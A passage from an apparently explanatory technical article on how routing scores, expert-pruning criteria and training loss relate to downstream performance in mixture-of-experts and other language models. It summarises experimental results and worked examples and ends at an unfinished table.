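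Another experiment in the same paper suggests how much of routing depends on similarity alone. The researchers replaced the learned router in a one-billion-parameter model with one that kept a running average of the tokens each expert had received. It sent each token to the experts with the most similar averages, with a correction for load. The new router received no gradient from the loss, so it could not have learned which experts improved the prediction. Its training perplexity was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for the learned router with the same kind of correction.

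Such a router can work because the experts adapt to whatever tokens it sends them. An expert that has trained on similar tokens will usually be a better choice than a random one, which fits Chen and Yao's results. Routing by resemblance did worse on difficult cases. Its loss was 0.061 higher than a learned router's on the rarest tenth of next tokens but about the same on the most common ones, and the gap was also larger for tokens near the boundary between experts. Training to reduce the loss evidently helps learned routers in these cases.

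The coupling also has some effect on predictions. An experiment on OLMoE removed the part of each selected expert's input along its router vector, while keeping the route and gate weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this harmed predictions more than removing a typical one of 32 control directions. The router vector therefore points to information that the expert uses. In most layers, though, at least one control direction mattered more.

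These findings are compatible with the poor rankings in the earlier tests, because a strong response doesn't necessarily improve the prediction. Suppose the loss falls as the second coordinate of the layer's output rises and doesn't depend on the first. One expert outputs (5, −1) and another outputs (0.5, 1). The first response is more than four times as strong but makes the prediction worse, while the second improves it. The Wikipedia experiment measured responses even earlier, before the expert's nonlinear step and output matrix had determined the direction of its output.

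The correlation between scores and responses in OLMoE also declined after about 20,000 training steps, although it stayed positive. Training continued for more than a million steps, so a developer who used this correlation to measure routing quality would have concluded that the router got worse for almost the entire run.

In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) measured both how well experts fit a token and whether they improved next-token prediction. To measure fit, they identified the main directions among the token vectors each expert usually receives. They then calculated how much of a new token's vector those directions accounted for, after removing the part covered by higher-scored experts. They compared the selected expert with the highest-scored unselected one in 39 combinations of model, layer and rank within the route, across OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE.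 The selected expert fit the token better in all 39, but adding the lower-ranked selected experts clearly improved prediction in only 24. The other 15 results were inconclusive, so those experts may have helped a little, but their better fit does not show that they did.

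## Deciding which experts can be removed

A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few experts per token but has to keep all of them in memory. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) report in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that experts hold 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. They estimate that removing half of the experts would free 115 GB.

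In one-shot pruning, engineers run a sample of text, called the calibration set, through the model and calculate a score for each expert. They then delete the lowest-scoring experts in each layer and use the model without further training. Tokens that would have gone to a deleted expert go to the remaining expert with the next-highest router score.

The signal here is the score used to choose which experts to remove, and the outcome is the pruned model's performance. A good score could be very useful, because experts differ widely in how much their removal affects performance. In *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted single experts from Mixtral 8x7B. Some deletions raised perplexity sharply, while others had almost no effect.

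### Scoring an expert

The simplest score is selection frequency, the share of tokens that an expert receives. It ignores what the expert does with them. The expert activation norm (EAN), one of 16 criteria that Jaiswal and colleagues compared, adds up the lengths of the expert's output vectors. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, multiply each length by the gate weight and average over the set X_j of tokens that the expert receives:

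$$\text{REAP}_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\|E_j(x)\|$$

Suppose expert A receives 10 percent of tokens, with a gate weight of 0.2 and an output of length 1. Expert B receives 1 percent, with a gate weight of 0.5 and an output of length 4. A ranks higher by frequency, ten to one, but B ranks higher by REAP score, 2.0 to 0.2. Both experts contribute an average of 0.02 per token across all the text (0.10 × 0.2 × 1 for A and 0.01 × 0.5 × 4 for B).

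REAP leaves out how often an expert runs because, Lasby and colleagues argue, a total would favor frequently used experts and could remove specialists that matter a great deal on a few tokens. This aim is reasonable, but it depends on a choice about which tokens count, and the arithmetic alone does not make B more important than A.

### One formula for the scores

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, start from the damage that a removal does. Without expert j, the layer's output on a token changes by

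$$\Delta_j(x) = g_j(x)\,E_j(x) + \rho_j(x)$$

where ρ covers the rerouting: a replacement expert runs, and the other gate weights shift. Calculating ρ means rerunning the layer without each expert in turn, so one-shot scores ignore it. In principle this could be a serious omission, since a replacement that produced the same output at the same weight would make the change zero. In practice, ranking experts by the first term alone mostly selected the same ones for removal as the exact calculation did. The overlap was around 0.95 or higher in most tests on four models, with a low of about 0.85. But the comparison removed one expert at a time, so it doesn't show that the approximation holds when half of them go.

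The first term has three ingredients (how often the expert runs, its gate weight and its output length), and Liu and colleagues give each one a setting:

$$S_j(b,\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{N_j^{\,b}} \sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)^{\alpha}\,\|E_j(x)\|^{\beta}$$

N_j is the number of tokens that the expert receives. The formula gives a total when b is 0 and an average when b is 1. The table applies the formula to experts A and B over 1,000 tokens, of which A receives 100 and B receives 10.

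| Score | (b, α, β) | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | (0, 0, 0) | 100 | 10 |
| Gate-weighted frequency (SEER) | (0, 1, 0) | 20 | 5 |
| Summed output norm (EAN) | (0, 0, 1) | 100 | 40 |
| Routed contribution norm (RCN) | (0, 1, 1) | 20 | 20 |
| Routed contribution energy (RCE) | (0, 2, 2) | 4 | 40 |
| REAP | (1, 1, 1) | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mean activation norm (MAN) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 4 |
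| Mean squared activation norm (MSAN) | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 16 |

No setting accounts for the direction of the output, so an expert with long but unhelpful outputs can still score well.

### REAP against frequency

Lasby and colleagues pruned models with 21 billion to one trillion parameters. The table gives their results, in percent, with half the experts removed. The last column shows results for HC-SMoE, which merges experts instead of deleting them.

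| Model | Task | Unpruned | Frequency | EAN | REAP | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Coding | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 36.4 |
| | Mathematics | 88.7 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 72.8 |
| | Multiple choice | 72.1 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 54.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Coding | 58.0 | 30.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 41.9 |
| | Mathematics | 88.2 | 61.3 | 80.9 | 85.7 | 70.0 |
| | Multiple choice | 74.7 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 55.4 | 56.4 |
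| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Coding | 63.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 | |
| | Multiple choice | 75.0 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 69.2 | |
| Kimi-K2 | Coding | 63.1 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 | |
| | Multiple choice | 78.0 | 43.9 | 58.7 | 64.3 | |

REAP did better than frequency pruning in every comparison except mathematics on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the gap was under a point. The two largest models lost their ability to write programs after frequency pruning but kept nearly all of it after REAP.

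Tests with lighter pruning can hide the difference between the scores, which can appear suddenly as more experts are removed. With a quarter of the experts removed from Qwen3-30B-A3B, all three scores gave coding results between 55.1 and 55.4 percent. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) pruned the same model and tested it on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, where the full model scored 60.6 percent. Keeping the 96 most frequently used of the 128 experts gave 61.4 percent, slightly better than REAP's 59.8 percent. Keeping only 64 gave 1.9 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for REAP.

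### Where multiple choice and generation disagree

HC-SMoE groups experts with similar outputs and replaces each group with one expert whose weights are an average. The router then applies the group's combined gate weight to that single expert. Lasby and colleagues argue that this loses something no averaging can restore. If r is expert i's share of the combined gate weight of experts i and j, and r̄ is the fixed share in the merged expert, the mean squared error is

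$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(g_i+g_j)^2\,(r-\bar r)^2\,\|E_i(x)-E_j(x)\|^2\Big]$$

Suppose two experts output (1, 0) and (0, 1). On one token the router weights them 0.9 and 0.1, and on another 0.1 and 0.9. If the experts are merged, the best fixed blend is an even one, which has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 on each token. Pruning avoids this particular error because the router can still weight every surviving expert separately. The derivation assumes that averaging the experts' weights also averages their outputs, which is only approximately true of real experts, so the benchmarks are better evidence.

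On those benchmarks, whether merging or pruning works better depends on the task. On Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air, the merging method HC-SMoE scored higher than any of the pruning methods on multiple-choice questions, but it trailed the pruning method REAP by 10 to 18 points on coding. On creative writing, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.8 percent with HC-SMoE and 71.8 percent with REAP, but another merging method, M-SMoE, scored 72.5 percent.

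A multiple-choice test usually compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. When a model does write, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up. Consistent with this, Lasby and colleagues found that as responses got longer, the merged models' predictions drifted from those of the original model faster than the REAP model's did. The merged models' output was also more repetitive.

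Pruning can have the same problem as merging. Liu and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from an instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, using general web text from C4 for calibration. On multiple choice, the frequency-pruned model scored 73.2 percent and the MAN-pruned model scored 72.7 percent. On EvalPlus, a coding test, the frequency-pruned model scored zero, while the MAN-pruned model scored 86.8 percent.

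### Matching the score to the purpose

Liu and colleagues propose choosing the score according to how the model will be used. For a general-purpose model, they suggest MAN or MSAN, which favor the experts with the largest outputs on average and ignore frequency and gate weight. If the model has one known task and the calibration text matches it, they suggest a score that also includes frequency and gate weight.

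They reasoned that a general-purpose score shouldn't depend on the choice of calibration text, so they calculated every score on web text, code and mathematics and measured how much the lists of experts to remove overlapped. Switching from totals to averages raised the overlap most, and dropping the gate weight raised it further. Overlap alone is weak evidence that a score picks the right experts to remove, though, because a rule that always removed the first 32 experts would produce the same list for every text.

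The benchmark results support the general-purpose half of the rule better. With C4 calibration and a quarter of the experts removed, MAN or MSAN had the best overall average on all four models, beating the strongest earlier score by 1.3 to 8.8 points. On creative writing with Qwen3, however, MAN scored 57.0 percent, below frequency's 63.2 percent.

Support for the other half is mixed. RCN or RCE, which use all three ingredients, had the best average rank in three of six comparisons with matched calibration text. REAP, EAN and MAN each ranked best in one of the other three. The differences were often small. When a quarter of Qwen3's experts were removed, EvalPlus results stayed between 85.1 and 87.1 percent for all nine scores that Liu and colleagues tried.

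### Frequency as a weight

Frequency does badly as a complete answer to which experts to keep, but it can be a useful part of one. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, choose a set of experts whose outputs together represent the whole layer. One of their two methods, DCEP, describes each expert by the mean and spread of its outputs. It then adds experts one at a time to reduce

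$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \min_{j \in K} d_{ij}$$

where K is the set of experts to keep, d_ij is the distance between the output distributions of experts i and j, and w_i is a weight. The method can drop a busy expert if it keeps a similar one. The weight makes a poor match more costly for some experts than for others, and the authors use selection frequency for it by default.

Adding frequency weights raised DCEP's average score from 51.0 to 58.8 percent with half the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B removed. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the average stayed at 29.4 percent. More elaborate weights based on router scores did about as well as frequency weights.

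Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026) rely less on frequency in *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*. They repeatedly find the two most similar experts in a layer and remove the one that runs less. By their measure, the average similarity between experts was above 0.886 in every layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. But this measure is based only on when experts run (during which kinds of reasoning step and at which stages of the solution), not on what they compute.

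### Experts that matter together

A score that rates experts singly can't tell whether removing two of them does more harm than removing each alone. Tseng and colleagues address this with a method called HOPE. If P is the set of removed experts and S the token's original route, they estimate the damage on that token as

$$Z = \Big(\sum_{j \in P \cap S} g_j(x)\,\|E_j(x)\|\Big)^2$$

Squaring the sum creates a term for every pair of removed experts that would have run together. Suppose experts 1 and 2 each contribute 1 on the same token, and expert 3 contributes 1.2 on a different one. An engineer who removes the two experts with the smallest individual contributions would pick 1 and 2, and the total damage would be (1 + 1)² = 4. Removing experts 1 and 3 would do less damage, 1² + 1.2² = 2.44. HOPE collects the average terms in a matrix and searches for the set of experts with the lowest total.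 Without the pair terms, it selects the same experts as REAP, so any difference in results comes from those terms.

In GLM-4.5-Air, the pair terms were on average a third the size of the individual terms. In tests on three models with 40 or 50 percent of the experts removed, HOPE ranked best of five methods, with an average rank of 1.58, followed by REAP at 2.42. On agentic coding, where a model works through a software problem in many steps, HOPE beat REAP by an average of 2.8 points and by as much as 6.1 at high pruning rates. Its advantage was less consistent with lighter pruning. Frequency ranked last in 43 of the 54 conditions.

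HOPE uses only the lengths of outputs, so it can't detect when two experts do the same thing. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues handle this case by comparing the pruned layer's actual output with the original. Their method, OptEP, gives each expert an adjustable value between 0 and 1, tunes all the values together to reduce the difference, and keeps the experts with the highest values. With 48 of its 128 experts left, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 48.9 percent on LiveCodeBench when pruned with OptEP and 38.4 percent when pruned with REAP. Both methods still treat each layer separately, so they miss interactions between layers.

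### How the calibration text changes the ranking

Expert A had a higher frequency than expert B because it received ten times as many tokens. On computer code, the router might instead send 2 percent of tokens to A and 12 percent to B, giving B the higher frequency. If the gate weights and output lengths stayed the same, REAP would still be 0.2 for A and 2.0 for B, but their total contributions would no longer be equal, at 0.004 for A and 0.24 for B.

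This sensitivity can matter more than the choice of score. When Liu and colleagues used C4 for frequency pruning, Qwen3 could not solve any EvalPlus problems. When they used coding text at the same pruning rate, it reached 86.2 percent, close to the full model's 87.1.

Jaiswal and colleagues, by contrast, reported that frequency did not depend strongly on the calibration set. The number of experts might explain the disagreement. Mixtral has only eight per layer, so each one has to handle a wide range of text, whereas the models that Liu and colleagues tested have at least 64.

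Averaging over an expert's tokens reduces the dependence on the dataset but does not remove it. Tseng and colleagues compared the REAP lists from two programming datasets, one of coding exercises and one of agents fixing software. Of the experts on at least one list, 61 percent were on both, compared with more than 95 percent for repeated samples from a single dataset.

Choosing experts with poorly matched calibration text can even be worse than removing them at random. Wang and colleagues used C4, which is mostly English, to choose a quarter of the experts to remove from Qwen3-30B-A3B. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the model scored 70.0 percent after pruning with REAP and 68.3 percent after pruning by frequency, but 73.4 percent after random pruning. Calibration text that closely matches the test can make a pruned model look better than it is. With GSM8K problems for calibration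 and half the experts removed, the frequency-pruned model scored 87.8 percent on GSM8K, above the full model's 86.4, but 27.4 percent on the harder problems of MATH-500, where the full model scored 90.0.

In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) combined two kinds of calibration text to prune Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 512 experts per layer, for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about transforming colored grids. The full model solved 78 of 246 attempts. When REAP selected the experts using coding text, the pruned model solved 87 with 384 experts per layer and 66 with 288. A model that kept the 288 experts that ran most often on ARC puzzles solved 58. The best model with 288 experts solved 80. Nguyen and Trinh made it by starting from the REAP selection and replacing up to 16 experts per layer that were hardly used on the puzzles.

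The frequency and REAP lists differ in both scoring method and calibration text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Nguyen and Trinh also chose among the lists using these same puzzles, which makes the chosen list look somewhat better than it is.

### Before relying on a pruned model

Loss on existing text can be measured without generation, but it did not reliably track how many attempts pruned models solved when Nguyen and Trinh measured it on solutions to their puzzles. The 288-expert frequency list raised cross-entropy by 0.020 per token and the 384-expert REAP list by 0.017, yet the model solved 58 attempts with the first and 87 with the second. The 288-expert REAP list raised cross-entropy by 0.069, but the model solved slightly more attempts with it than with the frequency list. A pruned model should therefore be tested by having it generate complete answers to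 the tasks it is for, at the exact pruning rate planned.

A list of experts that works well for one kind of answer can fail on another. The adjusted list did very well on grids, but when the model used it to write programs, 91 of 248 failed to compile, compared with 1 of 144 for the 384-expert REAP list. Routing data could have revealed the problem earlier, because the experts removed under the adjusted list had handled 31 percent of the routing for program tokens, compared with 18 percent for those removed under the REAP list. In a controlled comparison, adding eight experts per layer, most of them chosen for program tokens, cut the failure rate from 38 to 5 percent.

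How often a model finishes its reasoning within the token limit can be misleading on its own. After frequency pruning, the completion rate rose from 70 to 85 percent of attempts, but the model was stopping too early and solving fewer puzzles.

Comparing the pruned and unpruned models on the same prompts and random seeds shows which answers changed, as well as how the total changed. For the frequency list, 23 attempts became correct and 43 became wrong. A randomly pruned model is a useful second baseline. If it does well on a test, that test can't show that the score used to choose experts chose good ones. With a quarter of its experts removed at random, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 71.6 percent on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU in tests by Wang and colleagues, but zero on LiveCodeBench in tests by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues.

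If accuracy falls after pruning, repeating the test with a few worked examples in the prompt can help explain why. Jaiswal and colleagues found that pruning mainly harmed the ability to follow instructions, and that examples or further training recovered much of the lost performance. A model that recovers in this way may still have the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

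## Choosing checkpoints and settings by training loss

Developers rely on training loss more than on any other signal. They use it to choose a model's size and settings and to decide which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to keep. Many instead track validation loss, which is usually close to training loss in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text.

Loss is a sensible guide because answering a question is itself a prediction of text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, write the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x as

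$$p(y \mid x) = e^{-\ell(y \mid x)}$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy of the answer given the prompt, added up over its tokens. A model that predicts text better in general will tend to have a lower ℓ as well. But ℓ covers only the tokens of one answer, while the training loss averages over every token in the corpus.

Suppose one token in a hundred belongs to a worked calculation. Model A has a cross-entropy of 0.10 on those tokens and 2.02 on the rest, and model B has 0.15 and 2.00. B has the lower overall average, 1.98 to A's 2.00. But on a 20-token calculation, A gives the correct text a probability of e⁻², or 13.5 percent, and B gives it e⁻³, or 5.0 percent.

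Another limitation of loss is that it depends only on the probabilities a model produces. Most models go through further training before people use them, such as fine-tuning on examples of a task, and how well that works depends on the model's parameters. Two models can produce the same probabilities, and therefore the same loss, with very different parameters.

### Two early results

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) showed that models with equal loss can differ in how useful they are. Liu, Xie and colleagues generated artificial text from a known grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss (3.196). They trained one model normally and another with an extra objective meant to make its internal representations less useful. They also considered a "lookup table", a hypothetical model whose representation of a sentence is just the exact probabilities of the missing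 word. They trained a simple classifier on each model's representations to identify hidden grammatical symbols.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had a perfect loss and the worst accuracy on both tasks. This proves that loss doesn't fully determine performance, but the cases are artificial. Nobody trains a model to have bad representations, and models of real text are far from the lowest possible loss.

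Du and colleagues argued that loss is a good guide to downstream performance in ordinary language models. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on both TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene), −0.975 on GSM8K and −0.804 on MMLU.

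Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because loss falls and scores rise over almost any training run. The two will correlate strongly across a run's checkpoints even if neither is much use for predicting the other at a given checkpoint. Better evidence that loss tracks performance is that models of different sizes had about the same scores when they had the same loss. The result also held for 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch on a different combination of size and data.

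The two results are compatible, because Du and colleagues kept the corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed and tested their models by prompting, without fine-tuning. They also found that accuracy on four of the harder benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. A developer couldn't use those benchmarks to compare two models with losses above 2.2, even if one model's loss was much lower.

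### More experts, lower loss, worse arithmetic

The single curve no longer holds when models differ in their number of experts, a case that Du and colleagues had left open. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained a large family of 16-layer MoE models, varying the width (512, 1,024 or 2,048), the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number that run per token (k = 2, 4, 8 or 16). Every model in the main experiment trained on the same 125 billion tokens, of which 32 billion were mathematics.

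With width and k fixed, adding experts steadily lowered training and validation loss. Accuracy on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose as the loss fell. But accuracy on GSM8K rose only up to a point, after which models with more experts and a lower loss could do worse. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the loss on the answers likewise fell at first, then rose as training loss kept falling.

The team's explanation is that reasoning needs more training per parameter than memorization does. In their models, accuracy on the mathematics tasks peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the parameters of all experts. At a width of 2,048, each expert adds about 0.4 billion parameters over the 16 layers. A model with 16 experts therefore has about 7 billion parameters and trains on 18 tokens per parameter, while one with 128 experts has about 52 billion and trains on 2.4. If k is 2 and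 the load is even, each expert trains on 15.6 billion tokens in the smaller model and 2 billion in the larger one, which may be enough to store facts but too little to learn a procedure.

Models that ran more experts per token (a larger k) could reach a lower pretraining loss before their mathematics results began to worsen, and their best results were better. They also did better on reasoning at the same training loss or the same number of tokens per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues report that k hardly mattered when the number of active parameters stayed constant, so the benefit probably comes from the additional computation on each token. Adding experts still improved the mathematics results when that computation was small, but denser models did better when it was large.

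Raising k after training was not a reliable substitute. For a model with 128 experts trained with k = 2, using more experts per token sometimes improved accuracy on a single try, but k = 2 was best when the model generated many answers and the most common one was taken as its final answer.

The reversal also persisted after the team removed GSM8K problems and synthetic copies of them from the training data, and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K, though not always when they combined the two changes. Taking the most common of 128 answers raised accuracy but did not remove the reversal. Models trained mostly on Python code showed a similar pattern on two programming benchmarks. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one benchmark or one training run.

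The team acknowledges that the best number of experts could still be higher with more data. They also trained a model with 16 experts and k = 2 on one trillion tokens instead of 125 billion. TriviaQA accuracy rose from 27.9 to 53.5 percent, but GSM8K accuracy rose only from 31.8 to 36.3 percent. The additional text was mainly general web text, so this run doesn't test the effect of eight times as much mathematics.

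### Measuring loss on the answers

Calculating cross-entropy only on the correct answer to each test question removes the averaging problem. Nakamura and colleagues did this for every benchmark and called the result the task loss. As pretraining loss fell, task loss on GSM8K first fell and then rose, consistent with accuracy. A developer who logged task loss would have noticed that adding experts had stopped helping.

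Task loss can also help forecast accuracy. In a 2024 project cited by Nakamura and colleagues, Akshita Bhagia and others predicted task loss from a model's size and training data, then converted it into accuracy with an error of under two percentage points for mid-sized models. This is good evidence that loss can predict performance on a particular task, but only if it covers the right tokens.

Loss can mislead when it is measured on tokens other than the answers, even if those tokens come from the downstream task's own data. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in missing symbols in text descriptions of molecules, then used them to predict properties of molecules, such as activity against HIV. As pretraining continued, the models also got better at filling in missing symbols in the test molecules,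 but their predictions of the properties did not reliably improve.

Even task loss, the loss on correct answers, is an imperfect substitute for testing the answers a model generates. It scores only one way of writing the solution, so a model can lower it by matching that wording more closely. It also doesn't capture the errors that can build up as a model writes, and it did not reliably predict how many puzzles Nguyen and Trinh's pruned models solved. Task loss is most useful for small models whose accuracy is still near chance, and for narrowing a long list of candidates.

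### Models that become harder to adapt

The effect that Liu and colleagues found in artificial text also appears in models of real text, including ones far from the lowest possible loss. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to three trillion tokens of training. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint at three trillion tokens did worse than the one at 2.3 trillion, by about 3 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2 percent on ARC, a set of science questions. These figures are averages over three fine-tuning runs.

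The team did not find the same decline in a seven-billion-parameter model, at least up to three trillion tokens. The checkpoints also came from one run whose learning rate (the size of each training step) fell over time, so they differed in more than the amount of training. To remove this difference, the team trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch and lowered the learning rate to zero in each. Fine-tuning still did more damage to what the models had learned when pretraining was long.

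A simplified model suggests why. Imagine a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first, and treat fine-tuning as random noise added to its parameters. If each layer is a d × d matrix and the noise has standard deviation γ, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss of the noisy network by

$$\sigma\,(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)$$

Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also increases the damage from noise, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3 overall, while a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Without noise, both features would have lowered the loss. Because the network learns weak features last, extended training eventually does more harm than good if the network will later be changed. Fine-tuning is less random than noise, but in the small language models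 both did more harm as pretraining went on.

A smaller learning rate in fine-tuning limits the harm from long pretraining, but it also limits what the model can learn. Testing every checkpoint at one fixed learning rate can therefore exaggerate that harm. Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint and still found a decline on some tasks.

Developers normally lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with keeping the rate constant after a short warmup. They tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for every model. The table shows how the constant rate performed relative to the best decaying schedule on each measure. Midtraining is an additional training stage on higher-quality text.

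| Model | Stages before fine-tuning | Validation loss | Task score before fine-tuning | Task score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Pretraining | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | Pretraining | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | Pretraining and midtraining | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | Pretraining and midtraining | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |

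The constant rate looked worse on both measures before fine-tuning and better afterward in all four comparisons. An advantage of 0.3 points could easily be noise, but the consistency across comparisons is more persuasive. The benchmarks differed before and after fine-tuning, so the table does not show that the same abilities improved.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that pretraining loss was lowest at a moderate peak learning rate. But when fine-tuned on computer code, models pretrained with higher peaks had a better balance between learning the new material and forgetting the old.

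### Weight decay

Weight decay can cause the same kind of conflict. Its strength depends on a coefficient, which developers often set to 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports, for each of five groups of models, which coefficient gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average result after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets.

| Model group | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
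|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Choosing by training loss would have missed the best tested coefficient in four of the five groups. The exception, the group for the model with four billion parameters, is weak evidence that loss and downstream performance agree, because the researchers tried only three coefficients there.

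The group with 140 tokens per parameter had the clearest trade-off. As the coefficient rose from 0.1 to 0.3 to 1.0, pretraining loss rose from 2.609 to 2.621 to 2.706, and accuracy on general benchmarks before fine-tuning fell from 61 to 60 to 56 percent. But after fine-tuning on the reasoning datasets, the models with coefficients of 0.3 and 1.0 both did better than the model with 0.1.

The models in this comparison may differ in more than weight decay, because the researchers took the 0.1 model from another project and trained the other two themselves. The groups with 20 tokens per parameter allow more systematic comparisons, and three of them include 10 or 11 weight decay coefficients. But no group is large enough to give a stable correlation between loss and accuracy. In one check, removing a single model could change the correlation's sign.

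### Why flatness is not a replacement

Liu and colleagues proposed that a useful model sits in a flat region, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the loss. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss along each parameter. Their normally trained model had a trace of 8.0, compared with 19.3 for the adversarially trained one. The idea fits the overtraining results, since a model in a flat region should degrade less when fine-tuning changes its parameters. Yano and colleagues also found that models trained at a constant learning rate were in flatter regions.

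Other results cast doubt on flatness as a signal of downstream performance. Sagawa and Kojima found that the trace fell steadily as the chemistry models were pretrained, which should have meant steady improvement, but performance on the tasks leveled off or fluctuated. Nakamura and colleagues found that lower learning rates gave better reasoning at the same training loss, even though higher rates led to flatter regions by their measure.

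The proposed link between learning-rate decay and sharpness (the opposite of flatness) is also uncertain. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes a short test on a three-billion-parameter model. The researchers expected decay to increase sharpness, but sharpness was similar with and without decay. The test doesn't refute the link, since its training data differed from the original model's and the researchers suspect that 2,000 steps were too few.

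### A worked checkpoint choice

*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) gives an example of choosing between checkpoints. In pretraining, its models learn to predict hidden parts of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. The researchers then fine-tune the models for 23 tasks, such as identifying sleep stages. One model, Atom-L, has 46 million parameters and trained for 50 epochs, or passes through its data.

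| Checkpoint | Pretraining loss | Mean accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 29 | 6.214 | 59.05% |
| Epoch 49 | 6.079 | 57.07% |

A developer who chose the checkpoint by training loss would keep epoch 49 and lose about two points of accuracy (averaged equally over the classes in each task). The final 20 epochs, two fifths of the training, made the model worse at its intended tasks. A second model, Molecule-L, lost about two points in the same way, with declines on 16 of the 23 tasks.

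The advantage of epoch 29 is probably somewhat smaller than it appears, because the researchers chose it for having the highest average on the same 23 tasks they used to report the result. Using three random seeds for each score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It would be safer to choose the checkpoint on separate validation data, or to choose it on some of the tasks and report its accuracy on the others.

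The result also doesn't show that a 30-epoch run would have been better. At epoch 29 the learning rate was still about half its peak, and it fell throughout the later epochs. A 30-epoch run on a normal schedule would have ended with a much lower rate. The accuracy loss could come from the additional training, the falling learning rate or both.

The chemistry experiment helps separate these explanations. Sagawa and Kojima saved 17 checkpoints over four epochs and tested them on 36 tasks. Average performance peaked before the end of the first epoch. When they froze each model and trained only a linear classifier or predictor on its representations, performance on 26 of the 36 tasks tended to get worse as the loss fell. Learning-rate decay can't explain that decline, because they kept the learning rate constant after warmup.

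Yet loss was a much better guide to model size in the same experiment. Larger models usually had both lower loss and better results on the tasks, so a developer could reasonably have used loss to choose a larger model, but not to decide how long to train.

### When to test the tasks

How well training loss predicts downstream performance depends on what differs between the models. Large gaps in loss between similar models are informative, but in experiments by Yano and colleagues, a model whose loss was 0.127 lower than another's still performed worse after fine-tuning.

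| What differs | What the loss can settle | What to measure as well |
|---|---|---|
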